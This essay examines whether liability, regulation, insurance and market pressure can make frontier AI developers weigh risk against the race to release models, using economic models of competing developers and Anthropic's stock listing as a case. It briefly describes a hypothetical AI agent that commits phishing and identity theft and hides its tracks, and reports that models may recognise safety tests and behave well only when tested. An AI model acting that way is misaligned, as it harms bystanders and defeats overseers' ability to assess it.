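# Whether law or market incentives can make AI developers weigh risk against the pressure to race

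## What law and markets can do about AI risk

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, gain customers and revenue by releasing better models before their rivals. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, sorts the risks from these systems into malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions, including loss of human control over a system; and systemic effects, such as those on jobs. Much of this harm would fall on people who neither built the systems nor paid for them.

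Developers already take some precautions. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Most risk management of this sort is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into legal duties. How careful a developer is therefore depends a good deal on the legal and market penalties for carelessness, and on how far it would fall behind competitors by being cautious.

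### Customers and third parties

A customer harmed by a faulty AI system has some leverage over the company that sold it. The customer can switch to a competitor, demand compensation or stop using such systems, according to Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who advocates AI liability and helped design a Rhode Island bill on it. In an ideal market, that leverage would be enough. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School who studies accident law, notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that customers who know exactly how risky a product is will pay less for a risky one. The maker then has the right incentive to limit the risk, even if no court ever orders it to pay.

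Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that consumers cannot judge the safety of aviation software and will be just as unable to judge that of a complex machine-learning model. Consumers can wait to see whether a product fails, but that is a poor plan if a failure may be catastrophic or irreversible.

People outside the transaction lack even this leverage. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals strangers' identities and covers its tracks. The user and the developer both profit, while the victims are not customers and so cannot put pressure on the developer by cancelling a subscription. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people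 other than those who decide on the activity and profit from it. Internalising the cost means making the decision-maker bear it. A developer that bears none of it, and counts only its own costs, will spend less on prevention than the harm would justify.

Pressure from customers sometimes protects bystanders as well. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered both the people in the cars and pedestrians. A carmaker that fixes the brakes to satisfy its buyers also makes pedestrians safer. With the phishing agent, the interests of customers and bystanders differ. A very large disaster falls somewhere in between, because it would harm the developer and its customers as well as everyone else. The developer would take some of that harm into account, though possibly too little of it.

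### What a race adds

If a developer had no rivals, caution would mainly cost it money. In a capability race, where companies or states compete to have the most capable AI first, caution can also make it fall behind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, explain how this can lead companies to cut safety work. Testing, researching side effects and delaying releases take time and resources that a developer could use to move faster. Suppose each company values first place above second and second above third. If one company cuts its safety work to gain speed, its expected rank rises and its rivals' ranks fall, so the rivals have a reason to cut too. If they all cut, they finish in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier systems. Each company would have preferred that everyone be careful, but none could bring that about alone. OpenAI repeated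 the warning under its own name in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

The argument assumes that being first pays, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge is uncertain. Latecomers sometimes do better because they can free-ride on the leader's research and see what the market wants. A permanent contest to stay ahead creates the same pressure as a race with a finish line, at least while the gap between competitors is small. Askell and colleagues also treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They do not believe this, but they adopt it as a worst case because a company's other motives will usually push it towards caution.

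Competition between companies often helps the public. Sellers in a price war would like to end it, but antitrust law stops them from colluding because buyers gain from lower prices. When companies compete by cutting safety, both they and the public lose.

Making AI developers pay for all the harm they cause would help, but it probably would not solve the problem. A developer would still weigh those payments against the competitive position it would lose by being careful. Much of that position would go to a rival, so the loss to the company would be larger than the loss to society. The company would therefore still choose less caution than is best for everyone.

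Drug makers also profit from speed, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them, which has raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept. The US Food and Drug Administration must approve a new prescription drug before anyone can sell it, whichever company made it. A common rule, one that binds every competitor at once, removes the advantage that any one of them could gain by skipping the required step.

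### Spending more and going slower

AI developers can be more cautious by spending more on testing, security and researchers who look for faults, while developing at the same pace. They can also slow down by delaying a training run or a release, or by not building a certain kind of system. A law or market incentive may change how much a developer spends on safety without changing its pace. For example, a rich company can hire a large safety team and still release its next model on schedule.

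Accident law contains a close relative of this distinction. Courts have two basic rules for deciding who pays. Under strict liability an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Shavell separates the level of care from the level of activity, that is, how carefully someone does a thing from how much of it they do. Let x be the cost of care each time an injurer acts, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, h the harm if one happens, z the number of times the injurer acts and b(z) the total benefit. Society does best when

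b(z) − z · (x + p(x)h)

is as large as possible. Strict liability makes this the injurer's own calculation, since it pays for both the care and the harm. Under negligence, an injurer that takes the required care, x*, owes no damages. It maximises b(z) − z · x*, and the expected harm drops out of its decision about how often to act.

Suppose that proper testing costs $2 million per model release and still leaves an expected $5 million of harm to third parties. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both, so it releases only models worth more than $7 million to it. Under negligence, a developer that tests properly doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it releases any model worth more than $2 million to it.

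Speed is not quite the same as how often one acts, so the fit with AI development is loose. But Shavell says the same problem arises for any conduct that courts find hard to include in a standard of care, and his example is research and development. Weil expects this problem in AI cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have sufficed. He thinks they would likewise check whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build the system at all, given how little anyone knew about making it safe.

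### The instruments

Customers can influence AI developers by buying less from them, but only over risks that customers know about and have an interest in avoiding. Investors can influence developers through the price and supply of capital. If they expect trouble, shareholders can sell and lenders can ask for better terms. But investors share only in the company's costs, so harm to strangers worries them as investors only when some of it is likely to lead to lawsuits, fines or lost business for the company.

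Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. Safety regulation sets public rules for what a developer must do beforehand, such as testing, reporting or submitting to audits.

Insurance turns an uncertain liability into a regular premium. How this affects a developer's incentives depends on how much the insurer can see. Shavell shows that if the insurer can observe how careful its client is, it can set the premium at the expected harm given that level of care, so the client saves money by being careful, just as it would without insurance. If the insurer cannot observe this, full cover would leave the client with little reason to take care. The usual result is partial cover, under which the client still bears some of the risk and takes somewhat less care than it should.

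Insurance and liability combine law and markets. A liability insurer has a risk to price only if a court can order its client to pay. The cost of that liability then affects premiums, what investors will pay for the company, and what the company charges. Shavell's *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* gives two reasons for setting a company's liability to strangers equal to the harm. The company takes appropriate care, and its prices reflect the full social cost of production, so customers take that cost into account when they decide what to buy.

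### Liability or regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984) is the standard treatment of whether liability or regulation, the two public instruments, better suits a given risk. In its analysis, the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue the injurer, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), models the first three factors.

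Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation does, because it leaves decisions about precautions to the party that knows its own activity best. A regulator that cannot tell one company's risk from another's must set a single standard, which will be too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Weil adds that experts disagree widely about how large the risks from AI are, and a legislature needs some agreement before it can impose costly rules, whereas a court needs only a plaintiff with a real injury. This is a good point, but it assumes that developers can estimate what they might have to pay for. Askell and colleagues doubt this because neural networks are hard to interpret, and they note that an overconfident company will invest too little in precautions. In an extension of Shavell's model, injurers who underestimate a risk likewise take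 too little care, even under liability. Regulators also struggle, since evidence on AI risks emerges slowly. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench measures that do not work and late ones may leave society exposed. Developers very probably know more than governments about their own systems, but they may still not know enough to estimate their liability.

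Companies' limited ability to pay damages is a reason to favour regulation over liability. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages beyond that sum does not deter it any further. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. Rules that apply before any harm occurs do not depend on the company's wealth.

The case for regulation is also stronger where lawsuits are unlikely, either because victims cannot trace the harm to its source or because the harm is spread thinly over many people. Askell and colleagues give the example of declining trust in online sources, for which a court could hardly hold any one company responsible.

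The liability system incurs administrative costs only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to check conduct whether or not anything goes wrong. But lawsuits are expensive. Several estimates that Shavell cites put the administrative cost at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

The model shows how inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit combine. Society would like each party to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If victims sue with probability q, and the injurer's assets are y, then it will in fact minimise

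x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

Under liability alone, a company takes too little care if it might not be sued for the harm it causes or could not pay for all of it. If the chance of a suit or the company's ability to pay is low enough, regulation works better than liability. Regulation also works better if companies pose similar risks, because a single standard then fits them all reasonably well, and that may be true of the few developers at the frontier. In the middle range, it is best to use both. The regulator sets a minimum standard, which can be lower than it would need to be without liability, and the threat of damages pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If companies would almost never be sued or could pay only a small fraction of the harm, liability adds nothing to a well-set rule.

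Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical private injury and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. AI risk includes both kinds of harm. Identity theft by a runaway agent looks like an ordinary tort, with victims who can identify their losses and a developer that can afford to pay. A disaster that affected millions would look much more like the environmental hazards. Weil ranks liability above detailed rules and licensing, but his essay does not address harm that exceeds a developer's assets, so his case is most convincing for smaller injuries.

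None of the four determinants concerns rivals. In Shavell's model, each party chooses its level of care alone, and nobody gains when somebody else slows down. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a country with strict rules may lose developers to one with lax rules. They also consider the possibility that a single advance puts one company years ahead of the rest. The prize might then be so large that neither customers' reactions nor the prospect of a lawsuit would influence companies much, and Askell and colleagues think oversight before the fact would be more likely to work. Governments face a similar problem, since a state that fears falling behind another has a reason to demand less of its own developers.

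Four questions therefore apply to any law or market pressure that is supposed to make developers more careful:

- Does it cover harm to third parties, or only harm to customers?
- Does it bind a developer's rivals as well?
- Does it affect the speed of development, or only the amount that developers spend on safety?
- Can governments adopt it, and keep it, while states compete with one another?

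## Models of competing developers

In several models, companies race each other, so the care each one takes depends on how fast the others go, unlike in Shavell's model of accidents. Their results differ on some points, notably whether more competitors or more openness makes a race more dangerous. All of the models are theoretical, so they can show which incentives follow from a set of assumptions, but not how large the risk from AI is.

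### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out an early model of competing AI developers. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

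A simple model of a race between two teams shows the mechanism. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, both between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the higher c − s wins, and the more capable team wins a tie. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and both know it. If the stronger team chooses a safety level above 0.2, the weaker one can overtake it by cutting its own safety, and it will, since losing is worth nothing. The stronger team therefore chooses 0.2, the size of its lead, and the probability of disaster is 80%.

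Now suppose that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and that each is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If both choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d, which raises its expected payoff by d · s. But the cut also makes each win less likely to be safe, which lowers its expected payoff by d/2. The gain and loss balance at s = 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. If capabilities were known, the lead would average one third and the probability of disaster would be 67%. Adding a third team raises the probability of disaster to 67% without information and 75% with it.

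In *Racing to the precipice*, too, extra teams can increase the danger. Information about rivals also increases it, which its authors call surprising. In the example, a team that knows a rival is close cuts its safety to the level its lead allows, while an uninformed team hedges. Enmity between teams can also add to the danger. If the loser in the example got half the benefit of a rival's safe AI, the stronger team could double its safety level to 0.4.

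A legal minimum works well in this race if it binds both teams. With a minimum safety level of 0.6, the stronger team can choose 0.8 and still win. If the minimum bound only the stronger team, the weaker one would win with a safety level just under 0.4. A penalty can also work if the teams can pay it. If the team that causes a disaster has to pay 1, the weaker team wants to win only if its safety level is above 0.5, so the stronger team can choose 0.7.

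### Racing for a prize not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of developing AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe ("doom") but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

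Firms in the model expect to gain from achieving AGI below a critical market size, but above it they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that firms do this because a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose a company gains 50 from winning safely and loses 100 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. The expected value of winning is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. If the company quits and a rival wins, it still has a 40% chance of losing 100, an expected value of −40, so it stays in the race.

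This comparison would change if only the company whose system caused the catastrophe were liable for it. In the example, quitting becomes the better choice once the company expects to pay more than 75 in damages on top of the 100 it loses anyway. However, the company might not survive a catastrophe on that scale, and then it could not pay the damages.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a way around this difficulty. It derives a similar zone, the "suicide region", in which firms invest as fast as they can despite negative expected returns, but concludes that well-designed private liability can still deter unsafe deployment. In its model, the leading firm cannot tell beforehand how bad a failure will be if its AI turns out to be misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Small and existential disasters have the same underlying cause, so deterring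 the small ones also makes the existential ones less likely. I find this plausible only for dangers that also cause smaller disasters, and only if the firm expects those disasters to cost it more than coming second would.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, regulation of resources, devices that let a firm commit itself to caution, and a cautious public project can each improve matters in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too. Limits on computing power have mixed effects. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm then has enough for both speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita also suggests that firms may sincerely want rules for the whole industry, since common constraints relieve the pressure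 to sacrifice safety.

The case for consolidation depends on how the race works. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analysed a game in which players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival once it passes an unknown threshold. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players makes the equilibrium less reckless. A merger of three developers into two could therefore increase the risk in this game, although it would reduce the risk in Polborn's other model.

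### When rivals can hold back

In the models of Armstrong and of Bueno de Mesquita, each competitor decides only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, they ask when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government order.

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). The safety threshold, which reflects both alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which this happens, can rise as capability gets further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at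 rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

Two firms that start at the safety threshold can either race or pace, where pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
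| Low: below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
| Intermediate: between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| High: above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of the situation is not |

The cutoffs compare the hazard with the profit growth a firm gives up by pacing. If both firms pace, each gives up (1 − g)α of growth from its own progress but avoids (1 − g)β of damage from its rival's. When the hazard is below the difference, (1 − g)(α − β), pacing together is worth less than racing together, and either firm would break away. Against a rival that always races, a firm that slows down gives up the full (1 − g)α. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does.

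At intermediate hazards, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, where α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½ put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. A firm with a small lead expects its rival to race whatever happens. Waiting for the rival to catch up and then racing is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, while racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If it expected the rival to catch up and then pace, it would wait.

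At intermediate hazards, a legal limit on speed could change what each firm expects of the other, and pacing might then continue without enforcement. At low hazards, firms would want to break the limit for as long as it lasted. A hazard that is low for the firms may still be unacceptable to the public, because in this model the firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of the wider losses into account. Liability could therefore help slow a race even if it didn't change the reward for winning. Faster progress on safety also favours pacing, but when the hazard rises in proportion to how far the firms are ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

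Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone can react, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed. If safety advances at half the top speed, a six-month lag gives the firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. At low hazards, pacing fails regardless of the lag, and at high hazards it can survive any lag. In between, if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a developer's internal progress could shorten the lag. A reporting duty that covered only released models would leave it unchanged.

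### The value of a month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the race quantitatively and distinguishes two causes. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers divide their compute (the chips and data centres they run) between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half of compute goes to capability research and 5% to safety research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

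The danger at any moment depends on how capable the models are, how quickly they are improving and how much the developers have learned about safety:

hazard = (danger at the current capability + danger per step × speed) · e^(−S)

In the baseline, a year of safety research adds 1.03 to S, the accumulated safety knowledge, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. Going slower gives developers more time to learn but also means more months spent with dangerous systems. The "value of a month" is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, and it is 8.3% when developers race at full speed.

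A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three have at stake. Each developer maximises

e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (Πp + B),

where H is the industry's cumulative hazard, T the developer's arrival date, r its monthly discount rate, B the value of the company without the prize, Π the prize for commercial leadership and p the chance of winning it. Arriving earlier raises p. In the baseline, a year's head start over two level rivals raises it from one third to 55%.

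A developer that speeds up endangers its rivals' stakes as well as its own, but it counts only its own. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The developer also takes some of the prize from its rivals. This second effect, the contest, brings no gain to the industry as a whole, since one of the three developers will win the prize anyway. A common rule that sets one research share for all three to maximise their joint value would account for the whole hazard and ignore the contest.

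With N developers, a common rule accepts another month of delay if the value of a month is at least r, or 0.25%. A racing developer accepts it only if the value is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value and κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. With three developers, this comes to 0.25% for discounting, 0.50% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest. The total is 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

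| What drives the developers | Required value of a month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality and contest | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates; the other figures are his own.

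### Why the causes do not add up

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to its level under the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

The order matters because the two causes multiply. A month's head start is worth 2.75% to a developer, of which 2.5 percentage points come from better odds of winning the prize. A developer that counts only a third of the damage its speed causes will accept three times as much hazard for the same gain, or 8.25%. Making it count all of the damage removes this multiplier but not the incentive to win the prize. The developers then slow down a great deal, but they still take more than five times the risk they would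 under a common rule.

This split depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. Gan also runs the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, which makes the externality the larger cause. Liability looks considerably better in this milder scenario, because making each developer count all the hazard it creates would reduce the risk from 25% to about 8%, compared with 3.8% under the common rule.

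The externality in Gan's model is also narrower than the one liability law deals with, because it covers only the rivals' stakes and excludes harm to the public. If developers had to count that harm too, they would slow down further. Given the hurdles, a developer would choose the common-rule pace if it treated the loss from a catastrophe as about 33 times its own stake. The harm to everyone else could easily exceed that. But a catastrophe in this model wipes out the developer, so damages owed afterwards add nothing to what it already stands to lose. It would have to pay for the risk in advance, for example through a charge or an insurance premium that rose with its speed.

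### Standards, pledges and common rules

Safety standards do less in Gan's model than in the two-team race, because a developer can meet the standard and then speed up. If every developer must devote 25% of its compute to safety, the racing developers raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also governed speed. Faster racing also cancels 26% to 34% of the gain from making safety research more productive. Gan concludes by the same reasoning that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, would not slow the race.

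The 53.6% probably understates what a standard could do. A developer that puts a quarter of its compute into safety and three quarters into research has none left to serve customers. Developers in the model can do this because they don't consider customer revenue in their decisions. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their computers, so they could hardly offset a safety requirement as much.

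One developer's restraint also reduces risk much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from imposing the same limit on all three. Rivals would not always follow the cautious developer, though Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing only if the prize is more than three times the rest of a company's value. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. In Gan's baseline, it is exactly three times.

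The common rule is extreme, since it would have developers spend only 0.06% of their compute on capability research for nearly six years. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best outcome is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% probability of catastrophe. This seems a fairer indication of what a politically feasible limit might achieve, and in the model such a limit still lowers the probability of catastrophe more than a 25% safety requirement does.

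Developers could not simply agree on such a limit and trust one another to keep it, because each would gain by speeding up again and could still improve its odds of winning with a secret advance. Gan adds that an agreement between competitors may raise antitrust problems, although he distinguishes a limit on the pace of research from an agreement on prices or output. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification of AGI research slows the race during development but makes its final stage less stable.

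### Publishing the findings

Gan finds one other way to slow the race to the coordinated pace. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because each developer's research would move the shared frontier and bring everyone's arrival forward together. Each developer would then weigh the hazard against the benefit of speed in the same proportion as the industry does.

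In practice, developers publish less fully and less promptly than the model assumes. A developer that delays a release by some months gains a head start, and keeping research private restores the reason to race. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Gan treats the result as a benchmark, and it gives little support for releasing models openly under present conditions.

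Openness helps in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, but information makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the three models concern different kinds of openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race, a team learns how close its rival is and can only react by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch for a rival that breaks away and punish it by racing. Gan's developers receive the findings themselves, so there is no lead left to protect. A law that only required disclosure of who was ahead could therefore make the race more dangerous, though the same disclosure might help to enforce a limit on speed.

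### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and he says he checked all of its output. He presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any company's behaviour or the real risk. The 18 months, the 75% and the three developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and scenarios.

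Gan's model partly assumes the importance of the contest. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on research, then chooses κ so that the model reproduces this, which attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the externality cannot explain. The exercise shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race that fast while knowing the danger. It cannot show that developers are racing despite knowing the danger, because a developer that thought the danger was small would also race.

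For some inputs, no value of κ makes 50% research an equilibrium. This happens when the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, and keeping κ at its baseline value then gives an even faster race. It also happens when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the externality are then enough to push developers past 50%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though he argues that the probability during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. If it is not higher, the contest as Gan measures it deserves little weight, and the externality deserves more.

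The case for delay also depends on what developers learn about safety in the meantime. In the baseline, safety knowledge grows steadily with time, and half of that learning needs no dedicated compute. Without this learning, each extra month would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and there would be no reason to slow developers down, even under a common rule.

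## Customers, investors and Anthropic's stock market listing

The developers in Gan's model ignore what their customers pay them. Real developers have to consider that revenue, and they need investors to pay for chips and data centres years before it arrives. If customers or investors favoured careful developers, caution might cover its own costs without any new law. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers the best test so far. It presents itself as a safety-minded developer, and in November 2026 it sold shares to the public after warning buyers that its technology could endanger humanity.

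### What business customers want

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that safety helps sell AI models. Companies want models that they can easily control and understand, and avoiding disaster requires the same kind of model, he says, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The argument has some force. A bank that lets an AI agent into its payment system will be the first to suffer if the agent misreads an instruction, so it has a selfish reason to pay more for a model that follows instructions correctly.

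Large customers also have leverage. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that their share was more recently about a fifth and that they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. Individual users also matter, because Anthropic relies on people who like Claude at home to press for it at work.

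### Safety in the supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the limits of this kind of demand. In the model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or has to pay a fine. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

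The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every client.
2. It bargains with each client separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add with its own data, which benefits only that client.
4. The clients compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with the last step. Let n be the amount of safety data the provider uses and k the amount a client adds. The provider's data are less relevant to any one client's business, so they count only as n^ρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. Accidents become rarer as data accumulate. Each client chooses k to minimise

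A · b/(k + n^ρ)^β + λk.

Here b is the cost of accidents for a model without extra training, β measures how quickly training reduces them, λ is the price of a unit of data, and A is the profit a client loses when its unit costs rise by one. If clients add any data at all, they add enough to reach the same total:

k + n^ρ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Competition has its effect through A. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more trips, some of which a rival would otherwise have sold. Suppose two agencies offer close substitutes, rated 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1. For every dollar of profit that one gains from a safer chatbot, the other loses 40 cents, so together they gain only 60 cents. Each agency considers only its own gain, so it spends more on safety than would maximise their combined profit.

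That is a modest benchmark, since an industry could maximise its profit with quite unsafe products. Tsoy also calculates the level that is best for the companies and their customers together, leaving aside the direct harm that accidents do to customers. With β = 1, his formulas give these results:

| Number of clients | Safety level compared with the industry's most profitable level | Compared with the best level for companies and customers | Compared with the two-client market |
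|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% higher | 6% lower | – |
| 5 | 91% higher | 9% higher | 20% lower |

More competition thus widens the gap between what each client spends and what would suit the industry, but it also shrinks each client's sales and profits, so there is less to gain from making the product safer. In the example, the second effect is stronger, so chatbots are less safe with five clients than with two. With enough clients, the total can rise again, because the provider's training serves so many of them that the provider itself invests heavily.

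### Why the provider may do too little

The provider may skip worthwhile safety training because it pays for training before it bargains over fees. Suppose an extra round of safety training costs $7 million and would save ten clients $1 million each. The training is worth doing because the clients would save $10 million in total. But if the provider and its clients have equal bargaining power, each client agrees to pay only half of what it saves. The provider would collect $5 million, which is less than the training costs, so it skips the training. The clients would be willing to pay the $7 million together, but nobody bargains for them as a group.

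In Tsoy's model, a provider that underinvests in safety training can leave the final product just as safe. As long as clients add to the provider's training, they reach the same total however much the provider does. Safety is then only more expensive, because ten clients each pay for training that the provider could have paid for once. The product is less safe if the provider's best level of training would have exceeded what clients choose for themselves.

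In this model, moving liability between the provider and its clients changes little. If a court made the provider pay penalties that its clients used to pay, the provider would raise its fees by the same amount and leave its safety spending unchanged. Adding new liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it cannot, the extra cost mainly shrinks the business and may reduce spending on safety. A minimum standard never lowers total safety investment in the model, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which a weak standard can backfire.

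### Rare disasters and rival providers

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. His model covers frequent, smaller errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which decline predictably as training data grow. Clients can see these errors and lose money because of them. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that their own use of an AI system is very unlikely to cause and that would mostly harm strangers.

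Amodei's argument depends on the two kinds of safety going together. Sometimes they will, since a model that ignores instructions in an office might also ignore them somewhere more dangerous. But customers judge a model by its everyday behaviour. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a September draft of its prospectus that models may be aware of its safety tests, which limits what the tests can establish. If the developer has trouble telling a safe model from one that behaves well only when tested, its customers can hardly pay extra for the safe one.

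Tsoy's model also leaves out the race between developers. He sketches a version with several providers and finds that competition lowers fees without changing safety investment, because the providers compete over fees and gain nothing from releasing first. He also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful. Frontier developers face two pressures he leaves out, since testing takes time and a rival may release something better in the meantime.

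### What a new model is worth

Customers seem to reward new capabilities quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-month halt in releases would have left Anthropic selling old models against its rivals' new ones, though it would have lost less than 80% of its sales because many customers would have kept using the older models.

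Anthropic told investors much the same in the September draft. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, and said new models drive usage and therefore revenue. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace itself.

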